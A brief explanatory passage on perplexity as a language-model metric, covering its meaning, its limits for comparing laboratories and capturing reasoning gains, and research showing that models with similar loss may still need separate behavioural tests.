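A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text. Kim and colleagues' repeated training runs produced models that had nearly equal losses but had learned partly different things, so two models could both reach the threshold and still need separate tests of their conduct.
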